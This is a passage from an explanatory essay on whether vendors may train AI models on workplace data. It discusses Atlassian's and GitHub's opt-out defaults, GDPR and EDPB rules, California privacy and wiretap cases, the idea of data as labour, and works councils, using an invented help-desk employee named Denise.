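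An Atlassian help page could easily mislead a customer about this. Atlassian updated the page on August 13, 2026, four days before the change, under the title "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training". According to the text below the title, outside AI companies can't train on the data, but Atlassian may use metadata to fine-tune open-source models on its own systems.

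Atlassian made the change on August 17 as planned, according to a later version of its *Data contribution FAQs*. The company kept the defaults and the limits on refusal that it had announced in the spring.

### Work done on personal accounts

An employer can negotiate a good contract and still lose control of its data if its staff use their own accounts. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' content by default, but it changed the default for individuals. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic had trained on people's chats only if they turned on a setting, but that from September 25, 2025, its new privacy policy allowed it to do so unless they turned the setting off. Even after someone opts out, Anthropic may still process chats flagged for safety review or chats the person reports through the feedback buttons.

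Suppose the clinics' help-desk tool stops working and Denise pastes the patient's complaint into her own Claude account. The clinics' contract doesn't cover that account, and their administrator can't control its settings. Whether Anthropic may train on the complaint depends on a setting that Denise perhaps last saw when she was using Claude to plan a holiday. She didn't have her employer's documents or a patient's blood test in mind when she set it.

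GitHub's rules address part of this problem by excluding work in enterprise-owned repositories, even when the programmer has a personal plan. That protection may not cover a small firm without an enterprise account, or code that a programmer keeps only on her laptop.

Some employers respond with rules of their own. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves only university-managed Business or Enterprise licences for using Copilot on code that the university owns or sponsors. Staff may use a personal plan on that code only if they have turned off AI training and obtained written approval in advance. The rule is sensible, but the university doesn't control the settings on personal accounts, and someone with a deadline may not wait for written approval.

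Conversely, a worker can commit her employer to something it has never considered. Under its customer agreement effective October 1, 2026, Atlassian (2026) treats anyone who accepts the terms with a work email address as acting for the employer. If three people in the clinics' marketing team start a Free plan to organise a poster campaign, they bind the clinics to the agreement, and in-app data sharing is on from the start unless the clinics are exempt. The employer can later take over accounts that use its email domain, if it finds out about them.

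### Does a default count as agreement?

Under these contracts, a customer who leaves the default in place has given permission. GitHub's terms provide that users license their data for training unless they opt out. Atlassian's data-processing addendum (2026) counts a customer's use of the products, including the settings, as part of the customer's "documented instructions", so an administrator who has never opened the data-sharing page has still instructed Atlassian to share.

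The vendors can fairly say they gave notice. GitHub allowed 30 days. Atlassian began showing administrators the new settings on April 16 and finished on May 19, which left everyone 90 days to decide. It also offered a webinar and a checklist for internal discussions. That should be enough for a company with an IT department. In a smaller firm, the administrator may be an office manager who set up Jira years ago, ignores most emails from Atlassian, and could miss the notice.

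The practical argument for opt-out undermines the claim that customers have agreed. If vendors choose opt-out because people rarely change their settings, they can't also treat an unchanged setting as evidence of agreement. Participation would be high whether customers approved of the sharing or had never heard of it.

A vendor could find out whether customers agree to share their data by asking every administrator a yes-or-no question, with no answer preselected, and requiring a response before the next login. This would also address the worry about hearing only from unusual people, because everyone would have to answer. Neither GitHub nor Atlassian did this. They might reply that busy people click whatever closes the box, and some do. But a vendor that fears most people would say no has a reason to ask them.

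For users in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, GitHub lists AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require a person's consent but doesn't apply if their rights outweigh the company's interest. Users can object to this use of their data.

Atlassian's legal position is less settled. Before the change, the consultancy Seibert Group argued that a customer who agrees to Atlassian's service hasn't agreed to AI training, and that Atlassian needs a separate legal basis for it. It also called the contract's wording about improving the products vague. The addendum now in force is somewhat better because it ties the shared use of data to the data-contribution settings. But the clause permits Atlassian to improve its products "generally" and doesn't mention AI training, so a reader has to find out about the training elsewhere.

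Workers have even less say. Atlassian's customer agreement, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, leaves it to the employer to obtain any necessary consents from staff. The employer may have done nothing except leave a setting unchanged, but the vendor is still entitled to assume it has obtained them.

A better defence for vendors is that some uses of data don't need anyone's agreement. A supermarket counts how many people buy umbrellas when it rains without asking them first. If Atlassian learns only that thousands of firms search for "vacation policy", it is hard to name anyone this harms. The defence is strongest for common patterns like these and much weaker for in-app data, which starts out as whole pages and comments that people wrote for their colleagues. It also depends entirely on how well the de-identification works.

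### Paying for the right to refuse

Atlassian's price tiers drew a separate complaint. In *Premium customers*, a May 2026 post on Atlassian's forum, Farrier (2026) asked whether a firm on the Premium plan could keep its metadata out of the programme without upgrading to Enterprise. Under Atlassian's published rules, an ordinary Premium customer cannot. The only reply came from another user with similar questions, who thought seven years was too long to keep such data. The consultancy honicon, in *We need to talk about data protection, Atlassian!*, put the number of companies affected at about 300,000 and argued that data protection must not be a premium feature.

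The default for in-app data is harder to defend than it looks. Atlassian says that sharing improves the product for all customers, which would include those on Premium and Enterprise plans, yet it leaves their in-app data out unless they opt in. The most likely explanation is that larger customers have lawyers and security teams who would have objected. That is a good commercial reason, but it means that a firm's default depends on how much trouble the firm could cause rather than on how sensitive its data is. A ten-person law firm on the Standard plan may well have more sensitive data than a large furniture chain on Enterprise.

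Atlassian points out that every customer can refuse to share in-app data, the more revealing type, and that it excludes organisations with certain legal duties whatever their plan. It also maintains that metadata is harmless once pooled, and that the statistics it shares reveal nothing about health, location, staff or finances. Someone defending the tiers could add that cheaper plans always come with fewer options, and that nobody has to use Jira. Customers can cancel at any time, but after the initial 30-day return period, those who leave only because they dislike the new policy generally get no refund and still owe any unpaid fees for the current term. A firm with six years of projects in Jira would also have to move them elsewhere.

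The comparison with cheaper plans is less convincing because Atlassian has already built a metadata switch for Enterprise customers and could presumably show it to everyone at little expense. It may not want to lose the data from its many smaller customers, which is the free-rider argument again. In that case it is asking the firms with the least bargaining power to contribute the most, while Enterprise customers who refuse still get the improved product. OpenAI at least offers free tokens to some organisations that share their data, whereas an Atlassian customer on a lower plan has to buy a more expensive subscription to stop sharing.

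Vendors can offer an opt-out without tiers like these. GitHub also trains on individual users' data by default, but it lets all of them opt out, including free users.

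## The view that control belongs to the people in the data

Neither Denise nor the patient who paid twice for his blood test signed the contracts that govern their data. Supporters of the data-protection view think this settles who controls the data, because two companies can agree on price, storage and liability but can't sign away someone else's rights.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, follows this principle. It covers anyone the data identifies or could identify, whether or not that person has an account with the company, and it still applies when the data moves from one company to another. Vendors' contracts separate customer content from feedback and telemetry, but the GDPR doesn't. Denise's 94 seconds are personal data as long as someone can connect them to her. The same goes for a caller's voice, or a student's essay that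 a teacher pastes into a chatbot.

### One chat under the GDPR

Suppose the clinics are in the EU, and their help-desk vendor wants to train its reply-writing model on customers' chats. When the tool drafts a reply, the clinics are the controller and the vendor is only their processor.

Training serves the vendor's own purpose, so the vendor becomes a controller too, with duties directly to Denise and the patient. Under Article 28(10), this happens even without the clinics' permission. If the clinics do give permission, they must justify handing over the chats, because doing so for another company's purpose is itself a use of the patient's data.

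A vendor might try to remain a processor by describing the training as the customer's instruction. Atlassian's addendum leaves room for this argument because it counts a customer's settings as documented instructions. But European regulators look at who actually decides the purpose, so the wording may not help. The EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that companies developing or using AI models should work out their roles before processing starts.

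The vendor's new purpose must also be compatible with the one for which the clinics collected the data. Article 6(4) lists five things to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. The patient wrote to get his money back. He has no relationship with the vendor, and his message reveals that he had a blood test. Reading the chat to find out why the tool quotes the wrong refund time would probably be compatible, since this helps the clinics answer their patients. Training a product for other clinic chains is much harder to reconcile with the original purpose. Using Denise's data comes closer to being compatible, because she knows that a software company makes the tool and might expect it to learn from her ratings, though probably not from how long she takes.

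Finally, the vendor needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for the training. It can't rely on a contract, since neither Denise nor the patient has one with the vendor, and refunding a double charge doesn't require training a model. No law requires the training, nobody's life depends on it, and the vendor isn't carrying out a public task. That leaves consent and legitimate interests, and GitHub relies on the latter for its European users.

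The patient's message is also subject to Article 9, which bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. A company's legitimate interest doesn't qualify. The obvious exception is the patient's explicit consent, but the vendor can ask him for it only through the clinics. Without it, the vendor would probably have to keep messages like his out of the training set.

### When an employee says yes

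Valid consent must be informed, specific, unambiguous, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. European regulators presume that employees can rarely give consent freely. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators later replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote in a 2017 opinion that consent was highly unlikely to justify using data at work unless employees could refuse without adverse consequences. The EDPB kept this presumption in its 2020 guidelines on consent.

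The regulators' reason is the imbalance of power. Denise's manager may not mind if she refuses, but Denise can't be sure, and the same manager decides her shifts. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, even a perceived imbalance makes it hard for an employer to prove that consent was free.

Employers can sometimes overcome the presumption. The law firm Birketts notes that the guidance doesn't forbid them to rely on consent. In the EDPB's example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the staff who sit there for consent, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Consent might be valid for similar reasons if Denise could ignore a feedback button without anyone noticing, but probably not if a settings page showed her manager who had refused.

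Asking employees for consent where it isn't appropriate can leave an employer worse off than not asking. The Greek data-protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 in 2019 over its use of employees' data. The law firm Blake Morgan explains that the authority objected to PwC's reliance on consent.

If Denise's agreement doesn't count, companies will rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that doesn't require it. So a rule meant to stop employers from pressing her to agree could mean that nobody asks her. Defenders reply that she is still better off, because the company has to show that its reasons are good enough and she can object later. If she had signed a form, they say, the company might never have considered her interests again. Their reply is fair if somebody checks the company's reasoning.

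Denise's consent would also cover only data about her. When she clicks thumbs down in a tool that attaches the whole conversation, neither she nor the clinics can consent on the patient's behalf.

### The test for legitimate interests

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for Opinion 28/2024 because national regulators had no common position on training AI models with personal data. The opinion sets out a three-step test, and a company must pass every step before it can rely on legitimate interests.

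The company first needs an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. The help-desk vendor could therefore pass this step quite easily, though "improving our services" might be too vague.

The use of personal data must then be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result just as effectively. The vendor fails this test if a model that involves no personal data would do. The test is difficult for the vendor because a model can learn that refunds take ten working days from data that omits the patient's name, and perhaps from data that includes no real patient's message. The vendor could reply that staged examples aren't enough, but GitHub's use of Microsoft employees' data suggests that real examples can come from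 people other than customers.

In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB treats financial data as highly private, so the double charge would matter even without the blood test. It also gives a lot of weight to what people could reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create an expectation. Regulators may consider whether the person deals directly with the company, and whether the data will adjust the service for that person or change it for all customers. The patient doesn't know that the vendor exists and is unlikely to gain anything from the training, so the vendor has a very weak case for using his data. It has a considerably better case for using Denise's ratings.

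The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment about Meta by the EU's Court of Justice. The court accepted that a company may have a legitimate interest in improving its product. But it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, especially children's, given the scale of Meta's processing and because users couldn't reasonably expect it.

A company that seems to be failing this last step can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones, or waiting between collecting a dataset and using it so that people have time to exercise their rights. A company could also let people opt out from the start without giving a reason. The EDPB means this opt-out for the person the data describes, so GitHub's switch for individual programmers resembles it, but Atlassian's, which only an administrator can use, does not.

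The EDPB doesn't approve or ban products. National regulators have to apply the test case by case, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same help-desk tool.

### Objecting and deleting

When a company relies on legitimate interests, people can object under Article 21 for reasons related to their own situation. The company then has to stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Denise might object, for example, that her response times reveal a disability.

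The patient would first have to find out about the training. The GDPR generally requires a company that gets people's data from someone else to inform them, with some exceptions. But the vendor may know nothing about him beyond a complaint and an account number, so in practice the clinics would have to tell him. They may be reluctant to tell a patient who is complaining about a double charge that a software company also wants to use his message for training.

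People can also ask a company to erase their data, including when it has used the data unlawfully. A stored chat is simple to delete, but a trained model has no separate record of the patient to remove. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company broke the law in training a model, a regulator can fine it and can order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If the company can't erase only that data, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The regulator must keep the order proportionate and may take into account that the company could retrain the model instead.

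The EDPB's treatment of anonymous models leaves a gap, because the GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model, even if the company trained it unlawfully. The vendor could pay a fine for training on the patient's complaint and still sell the model, unless the regulator also ordered it to erase the model. This may be acceptable to someone who thinks privacy law exists to prevent exposure, since the model can't reveal anything about the patient, but it is much less satisfactory to someone who thinks the patient should decide what his data is used for.

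Customers also have duties. If a model still contains personal data, an organisation that uses it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, especially if a court or regulator has found that it did not. The clinics therefore have a legal reason to ask their vendor what it did with data about other customers' patients.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to use legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital rules (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The national governments agreed on their version of the package's data-protection part on October 21, 2026, and the Council of the EU announced the agreement the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

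This version is a negotiating position, not law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate with the Commission. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

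The governments want to add an Article 88bis to the GDPR that would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already rely on this basis, but that its legality is disputed. The new article would write it into law. On his reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data. They would also have to provide safeguards and respect the right to object whichever legal basis they used.

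Critics read the same text differently. In *AI* (2026), a statement from the campaign group noyb, the privacy activist Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the law would assume an AI company's interest comes first, and that the promised safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already contains them.

If Cornelißen is right, the vendor still has to consider that the patient has never heard of it, whereas on noyb's reading the vendor has practically won before anyone looks at his complaint. Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, because the new article refers to the existing clause on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. But a court might ask why lawmakers added an article on AI if they didn't mean to change the outcome.

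The governments' text is stricter about health data. Cornelißen explains that companies could include such data in a training set only incidentally, not collect it on purpose. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching anyone else. A vendor that serves clinics might struggle to call health data incidental, since it would appear in a large share of the messages.

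Other people who never chose an AI tool also have a stake in the outcome. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European education unions urged governments to reject a leaked draft of the article because it would let companies train AI on students' and educators' data.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main complaint was that the text did too little to protect trade secrets, so its vote was not mainly about AI training.

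### California's privacy act

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, and most state privacy laws leave out employees, with California's the main exception. Since January 1, 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees, job applicants and contractors the same rights as customers. If the clinics were in California and the chain was large enough for the act to apply, Denise could ask to see, correct or delete much of the data the chain holds about her. She could also tell the chain not to sell it, and the chain couldn't punish her for using these rights.

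A business in California doesn't need a legal basis to use personal data, but the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Denise's power to keep her data out of a vendor's training set therefore depends largely on whether the clinics are selling it. The act defines a sale broadly, as making personal information available to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration", which could include a discount.

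However, disclosure to a "service provider" isn't a sale if the contract contains the required limits. The state's regulations let a service provider use a client's data to improve the service it provides to that client, but not to work on another client's behalf. In the regulations' example, an email-marketing firm may study how people respond to one client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it can't use that client's mailing list to send emails for another business.

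A help-desk vendor that used Denise's edits to improve the tool it sells to all its customers would have a good argument that it was acting like the firm in this example. Its argument would be weaker if it used her edits for an unrelated product or passed them to another developer. If the clinics turned on OpenAI's data sharing to get free tokens, those tokens could well be valuable consideration. Even then, the exchange would be a sale only if OpenAI's use of the data went beyond what the rules for service providers allow.

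The act would do little for the patient, because it excludes medical information covered by California's medical-privacy law or the federal HIPAA rules. Denise also could not sue under it over an unlawful sale, because individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rest of the act.

### Callers and wiretap law

Callers in California can sue under a much older law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which prohibits outsiders from listening in on a conversation without the consent of everyone in it. It allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which makes class actions attractive to lawyers.

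Misael Ambriz accused Google of wiretapping, eavesdropping on and recording his customer-service call to Verizon, an American telephone company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*. Google's call-centre software can talk to callers itself or support a human representative during the call, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). The judge dismissed the first complaint in 2024 because of an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, but let Ambriz revise it. On February 10, 2025, she allowed the revised complaint to proceed.

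The main question was whether Google was a separate listener or just Verizon's equipment. Some courts treat a vendor as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the recordings for its own purposes. The judge in *Ambriz v. Google* took a broader approach, holding that a vendor counts as a third party if it has the "capability" to use the calls for its own benefit (Goodwin, 2025). She inferred this capability from Google's terms of service, which gave it a conditional right to use the data. It would be "illogical," she said, for Google to reserve a right to do something it couldn't do (Top Class Actions, 2025).

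Her reasoning could cause problems for the no-training default, because a vendor that promises not to train on customer content unless the customer agrees has reserved a conditional right to train. A flat ban on training might protect the vendor better in a Californian court than a default the customer can change, even if the vendor never trained on any calls under either policy.

Later courts have split. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, in which another judge adopted the capability test. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that a third court did the same in *Valencia v. Invoca*, where the callers alleged that the vendor could and did use their conversations for its own purposes.

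*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* is the case closest to the situation at Denise's clinics. A caller to a dental clinic objected that RingCentral, the phone provider, had secretly transcribed and analysed her call with AI. She sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The court dismissed the claim because AI analysis was central to the service RingCentral sold. It distinguished earlier cases in which companies had intercepted messages to target advertising, which was separate from the service they provided. A claim that RingCentral had used the call to train a product for other customers might therefore be harder to dismiss.

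| Case | Court and date | AI product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Northern California, February 10, 2025 | Call-centre assistant | California claims may proceed |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Northern California, August 11, 2025 | Pizza-ordering assistant | California claims may proceed |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Southern California, November 17, 2025 | Analysis of recorded calls | California claim may proceed |
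| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Northern Illinois, January 13, 2026 | Live transcription and analysis | Federal claim dismissed, but the caller may try again |

These rulings decided only whether each case could continue, not whether the vendor had broken the law. Another obstacle is standing, the rule that people who sue in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicts that *Popa*, a federal appeals ruling, will hurt cases like Ambriz's. The *Popa* court found no such injury in routine tracking that collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. But a recorded call about a medical bill is much more private, and the *Lisota* court found that secret listening was a real injury.

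Patients have also begun to sue over AI tools that record medical appointments. Farley and Saladrigas describe two cases in California state courts in which patients say doctors recorded them without consent. The AI-written notes allegedly stated that the patients had agreed.

### Cost, uncertainty and models that have already learned

Businesses object that all this is expensive. To train on the help-desk chats lawfully, the vendor would need to document its reasoning, remove health data, inform patients it can't identify and answer their objections. A large developer can hire people for this more easily than a start-up can. The Commission estimates that the Digital Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). But this figure covers the whole package, and the Commission published it without a full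 impact assessment, so it doesn't show how much the rules on AI training cost.

Looser rules may not help smaller firms either. The group noyb expects the largest American companies to gain the most, since they already hold huge amounts of European data and most European firms lack the money to compete with them. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness requires good regulation, because people invest and do business where they can rely on the rules. This applies quite well to workplace tools, since clinics that can't trust a vendor with patients' complaints may not buy its tool.

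The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to answer. A vendor can apply all three steps of Opinion 28/2024 carefully and in good faith and still not know whether regulators in Ireland, Germany and Italy will agree. In the United States, the same call-centre product may be lawful under federal law but still lead to a class action in California. Defenders of the current rules can say that a case-by-case test treats a refund query differently from a blood test, as it should. They can also point out that Article 88bis may not make the law much more certain if lawyers already disagree about what it means. Still, vendors would be right to want published decisions on real products.

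Critics also say that rights over a trained model are mostly theoretical. If the patient objects six months after training, the vendor can delete his message but can't easily remove its influence on the model. Retraining a large model for one person would be disproportionate, and regulators would probably agree.

This is a good reason to let people object before training starts, as the EDPB suggests with its waiting period. Removing one message from a dataset takes almost no work. Vendors can also wait to remove data until they train the next scheduled version of the model, and Atlassian has promised to retrain models after a customer opts out. Regulators can go further when a company has broken the law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

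### Enforcement

European authorities have enforced several of the rules that protect Denise. The Greek fine against PwC concerned employee consent. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers who had used the GDPR to demand data from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Turki reports that the companies had to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown that a human had meaningfully reviewed the decision.

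These cases show that workers can win under privacy law, but none involved training a model on employees' feedback. Regulators have acted on AI training elsewhere. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. X agreed not to use posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. The regulator could anticipate that case because X is a public website with millions of users. Training on help-desk chats happens out of public view, and Denise would need to know about it before she could complain.

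Access requests are one of the few ways to find out, and the Digital Omnibus could weaken them. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the Commission's proposed changes to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. They concluded that the changes would make such results harder for workers to achieve. An employer could, for example, refuse a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect her data. The institute represents the union side, and the sample is small and was chosen because the workers had won. But such refusals are plausible, since employees often ask for their records because they are in a dispute.

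Even if privacy law were perfectly enforced, it would not cover everything Denise contributes. Once the vendor has removed her name and the patient's from her corrected reply, her tip about phoning the branch is probably no longer personal data. The law would then give her no say over whether the vendor trains a model on it, and no share of what the vendor earns from it.

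## The view that workers should decide together and be paid

Supporters of collective control think Denise should have a claim on her corrected reply even where privacy law gives her none, because writing it was skilled work. She answered a patient for her employer and also produced a training example for a software company, but the clinics based her wage only on her work for patients.

She may also be helping to train her replacement. If the tool learns enough from its users' corrections, the clinics will need fewer people to answer the same number of messages. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026), in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response*, describe a similar demand for workers' data among companies that build robots. Their article shows factory workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu wearing cameras on their heads that record how they move. The article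 argues that stronger labour law and more power for workers should govern what companies take from the workplace.

Denise can't do much about this alone. She can't refuse to correct the drafts, because patients would then get the wrong refund time. She could ask for more money, but a vendor with thousands of users wouldn't notice if her corrections disappeared, and her manager could hire someone who didn't ask. If all 200 of the clinics' employees made the same demand, the clinics would have to listen. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief the Economic Policy Institute produced with the research arm of the American union federation AFL-CIO, argues that workers need "countervailing power", that they know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI.

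### Data as labor

Economists also make a version of this argument that doesn't depend on unions' traditional concerns. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) propose treating data at least partly as labour. They object that technology companies treat data as free, as if it came into existence when they collected it. In their view, ignoring the people who produce the data gives those people little reason to produce more or better data, spreads the gains unequally and increases fear of automation.

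Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, two of the paper's five authors, explained the reasoning for a wider audience. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, they describe a few large companies as monopsony buyers of data, meaning that these companies face so little competition as buyers that they can hold the price down. The companies also buy less data than would be best for everyone.

In an invented example, one developer buys corrections from office workers and has to pay everyone the same rate. A thousand workers will each write a careful correction for 5 cents, and another 500 will do it for 10 cents. The first thousand corrections cost the developer $50. To get all 1,500, it has to pay everyone 10 cents, or $150 in total, so the extra 500 corrections cost it 20 cents each. If a correction is worth 15 cents to the developer, it stops at a thousand, even though the other 500 workers would have accepted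 10 cents. If the developer pays nothing, it gets only the feedback people give anyway, which is often a thumbs down with no explanation.

Lanier and Weyl suggest three sources of pressure on the buyers. Competitors could offer people better terms. "Data labor unions" could bargain over payment, call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data. Governments could give users ownership of their data and consider a minimum wage for producing it.

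Their examples come from private life, such as tagging a friend in a photo or reviewing a barbershop. The argument changes somewhat at work. People who tag photos usually get a free service in return, whereas Denise's employer pays for the help-desk tool, so the vendor can't claim to have compensated her with free software. But she was earning a wage when she wrote the correction.

The idea also fits some feedback data better than the rest. Most people would call rewriting a reply work, because it takes effort and judgement, but few would say the same about taking 94 seconds to do it. Still, the case for bargaining over telemetry requires only that Denise is in the same weak position as someone selling labour on their own, even if the records aren't labour in the everyday sense. Her position is weak because the other side can easily do without her and can keep finding new uses for the data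 it already has.

### What a support tool learned from the best agents

The best evidence on what skilled staff contribute to such a tool comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents for a large American business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, answering small-business owners' technical questions by chat. Mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, the company gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. It read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

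The vendor could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the tool in different months. The researchers compared the change in agents' results after they got the tool with the change over the same period among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the comparison. In an earlier pilot, about half of roughly 50 workers were picked at random to get the tool, and the results went in the same direction. However, the researchers had no records for the pilot's own control group.

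Agents using the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The tool's training helps explain this pattern. The vendor fine-tuned the model on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long she took, and gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. These agents tended to ask more questions before proposing a solution and knew how to calm people down, habits that are hard to write into a manual. After the tool arrived, the less skilled agents began to write more like the most skilled ones. On a scale where 1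 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics customers raise also change over time. But when technical faults took the tool offline, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something lasting.

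The study therefore supports the claim that workers teach these tools, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the top agents' conversations rather than the rest of the training. The tool also may not have learned from corrections to its own drafts, which are what Denise provides.

The top agents had reason to worry about their pay. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and agents earned them by meeting targets such as chats per hour. Suppose Carla, a top agent, resolves 2.6 problems an hour against a target of 2.5, and a new colleague resolves 2. The tool raises the colleague to 2.6 and barely changes Carla's speed, so both earn the bonus. If the company then decides that too many people are reaching the target and raises it to 2.8, Carla loses her bonus partly because the tool has spread habits like hers.

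Carla's case is invented, and the researchers had no data on individual pay. Managers believed that agents may have earned more in bonuses at first, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. With the tool, customers became politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and newer agents were less likely to quit. But the researchers roughly estimated that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work.

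Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that top agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more closely, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. They warn that if these agents stop working out their own answers, vendors will have fewer good examples of how to solve new problems when they train later versions of the model. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that paying people for what they contribute to training could become important. An employer might therefore want to pay Carla even if it thinks it owes her nothing, because otherwise she has no reason to keep working out new answers for the tool to copy.

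### What a German works council can stop

In Germany, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, a body that represents them whether or not they belong to a union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer can't introduce such technology until the council agrees or, if the two sides can't reach agreement, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

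German courts read "designed to monitor" as covering any technology that can monitor people, whatever the employer intends. The Federal Labour Court has applied the rule even to a spreadsheet that recorded attendance. A help-desk tool that shows a manager how often Denise rejects its drafts would almost certainly qualify.

If the clinics were in Germany, the council could agree to the tool only on condition that the administrator removes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, deletes individual timings after a week and switches off sharing with the vendor. It could also insist that managers never use rejection rates in an appraisal. This is far more than Denise could get by writing to the vendor, and the council could make these demands before the tool had recorded anything.

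However, this right depends on the employer being able to monitor workers. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block employees' voluntary use of ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so the court found no monitoring that would give the council a say. A vendor that trained on every correction but showed the clinics nothing might escape co-determination for similar reasons. A works council is also in a weak position to demand payment, since German law generally leaves wages to agreements between unions and employers.

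An EU ruling in December 2024 limited what works councils can agree to. In case C-65/23, a German company had sent employees' data to its American parent's servers to test Workday, a personnel program. An agreement with the works council allowed it to transfer certain details, such as names and work email addresses. The company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers, and an employee sued. The EU's Court of Justice held that rules on employees' data in a works agreement must meet the general requirements of the GDPR, including the need for a legal basis and the limits on using health data. It also held that national courts must be able to fully review whether the use of the data is necessary, even when the employer and the works council have agreed that it is. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200.

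A works council can therefore add to Denise's protection but can't bargain away the protection she already has. If the council at her clinics accepted AI training in exchange for an extra day's holiday, the vendor would still need a legal basis for using her data and would still have to deal with the patient's blood test. The ruling makes collective agreements less useful as a shortcut for employers and reduces the risk to employees when their representatives negotiate badly.

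### Bargaining in the United States

American unions can bargain over more subjects but have less power to block a tool. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a private employer to bargain in good faith with its employees' union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer normally can't change these terms before bargaining. But the act doesn't force either side to agree, and if talks genuinely deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer.

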